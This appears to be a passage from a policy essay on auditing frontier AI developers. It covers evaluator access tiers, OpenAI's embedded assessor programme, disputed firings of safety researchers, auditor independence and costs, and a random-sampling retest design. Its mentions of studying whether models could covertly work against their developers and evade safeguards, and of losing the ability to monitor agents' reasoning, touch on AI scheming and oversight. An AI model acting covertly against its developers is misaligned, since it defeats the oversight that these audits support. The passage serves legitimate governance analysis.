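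Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one so far in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, so Anthropic could in principle hold back unfavourable reviews. A regulator should ask for a list of every review a developer has commissioned, because the published reviews alone may give too favourable an impression.

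OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

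Critics told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the voluntary effort but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge.

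Staff who aren't on the approved list have almost no chance of being sampled. OpenAI could instead give assessors its full staff list for the relevant teams and let them draw names at random.

### Can employees speak freely?

Interviews are useful only if employees can answer honestly without risking their jobs. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

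Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, even though "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reported that Wang warned the dismissals would discourage others from raising concerns.

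OpenAI gave a different account. According to its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. The next month, it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR.

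Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide who is right. But employees may become more cautious whichever account is true, particularly if they don't know what the three did wrong. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would help. Random interviews would also give some protection, because the employees interviewed would not have volunteered.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

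Audits are expensive, but the largest developers can afford them. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Staff time may be a bigger burden. For example, METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth while the researchers were still dealing with the incident.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets or become a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, or dividing secrets among different auditors. A system called PySyft lets both sides protect their data during a test, but so far Anthropic and the UK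 AI Security Institute have tried it only on small, non-production systems. Someone independent should also judge what the public can't see. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

There are also few qualified auditors. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He called whatever they don't reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

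Six people can't read everything, as Krell points out, but they can calculate the sampling error if they choose some of what they read at random. A small team should therefore reserve part of its time for random checks, even when the targeted work seems more urgent.

Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues would require more independence at higher assurance levels, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit. Illinois will let developers pay their auditors, despite the evidence from Gujarat. METR avoids taking fees from developers, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But a developer can still decline to invite it back. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than a ban on fees would.

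### Retesting a developer's internal audit

A developer could do much of the checking itself through an internal audit department, whose staff work for the company but report to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have one. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers went beyond narrow technical questions to cover company governance.

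Internal auditors can see secrets that a company won't show outsiders. They can also work all year, which helps because developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit may be out of date within months. Gomez and colleagues expect checks on a model to go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways around its safeguards, while checks on who can approve or stop a release should last longer and cost less. They see advantages in a team that combines an internal head of audit with outside specialists.

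The obvious weakness of internal audits is that the auditors depend on the company for their careers. Outsiders can test their work with the two-phase design that Barnett and colleagues studied. Suppose internal auditors check all 400 statements in a safety report, pass 385 and fail 15. Outsiders confirm the 15 failures and retest a random 55 of the passes. If they find one error among the 55, that suggests about seven among the 385, or about 22 wrong statements including the 15 failures. An estimate based on one error is rough, but the error would show that the internal auditors had missed something.

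The outsiders would need to see the evidence behind only 70 statements instead of 400, which limits how many secrets they learn. They should keep their choice of retests secret until the verdicts are in. They should also draw up the list of 400 themselves, because the company's board approves the internal audit plan and could leave out an awkward subject.
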